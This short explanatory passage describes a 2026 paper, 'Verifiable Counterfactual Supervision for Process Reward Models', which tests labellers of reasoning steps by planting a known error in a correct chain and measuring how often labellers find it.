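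Researchers can also test the labellers by planting errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) starts with a chain of reasoning known to be correct, makes one step invalid, and recalculates the later steps so that they follow from the mistake. Because the position and type of the first error are known, researchers can measure how often a labeller identifies them correctly. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but a labeller that misses many of them can't be trusted with real failures.
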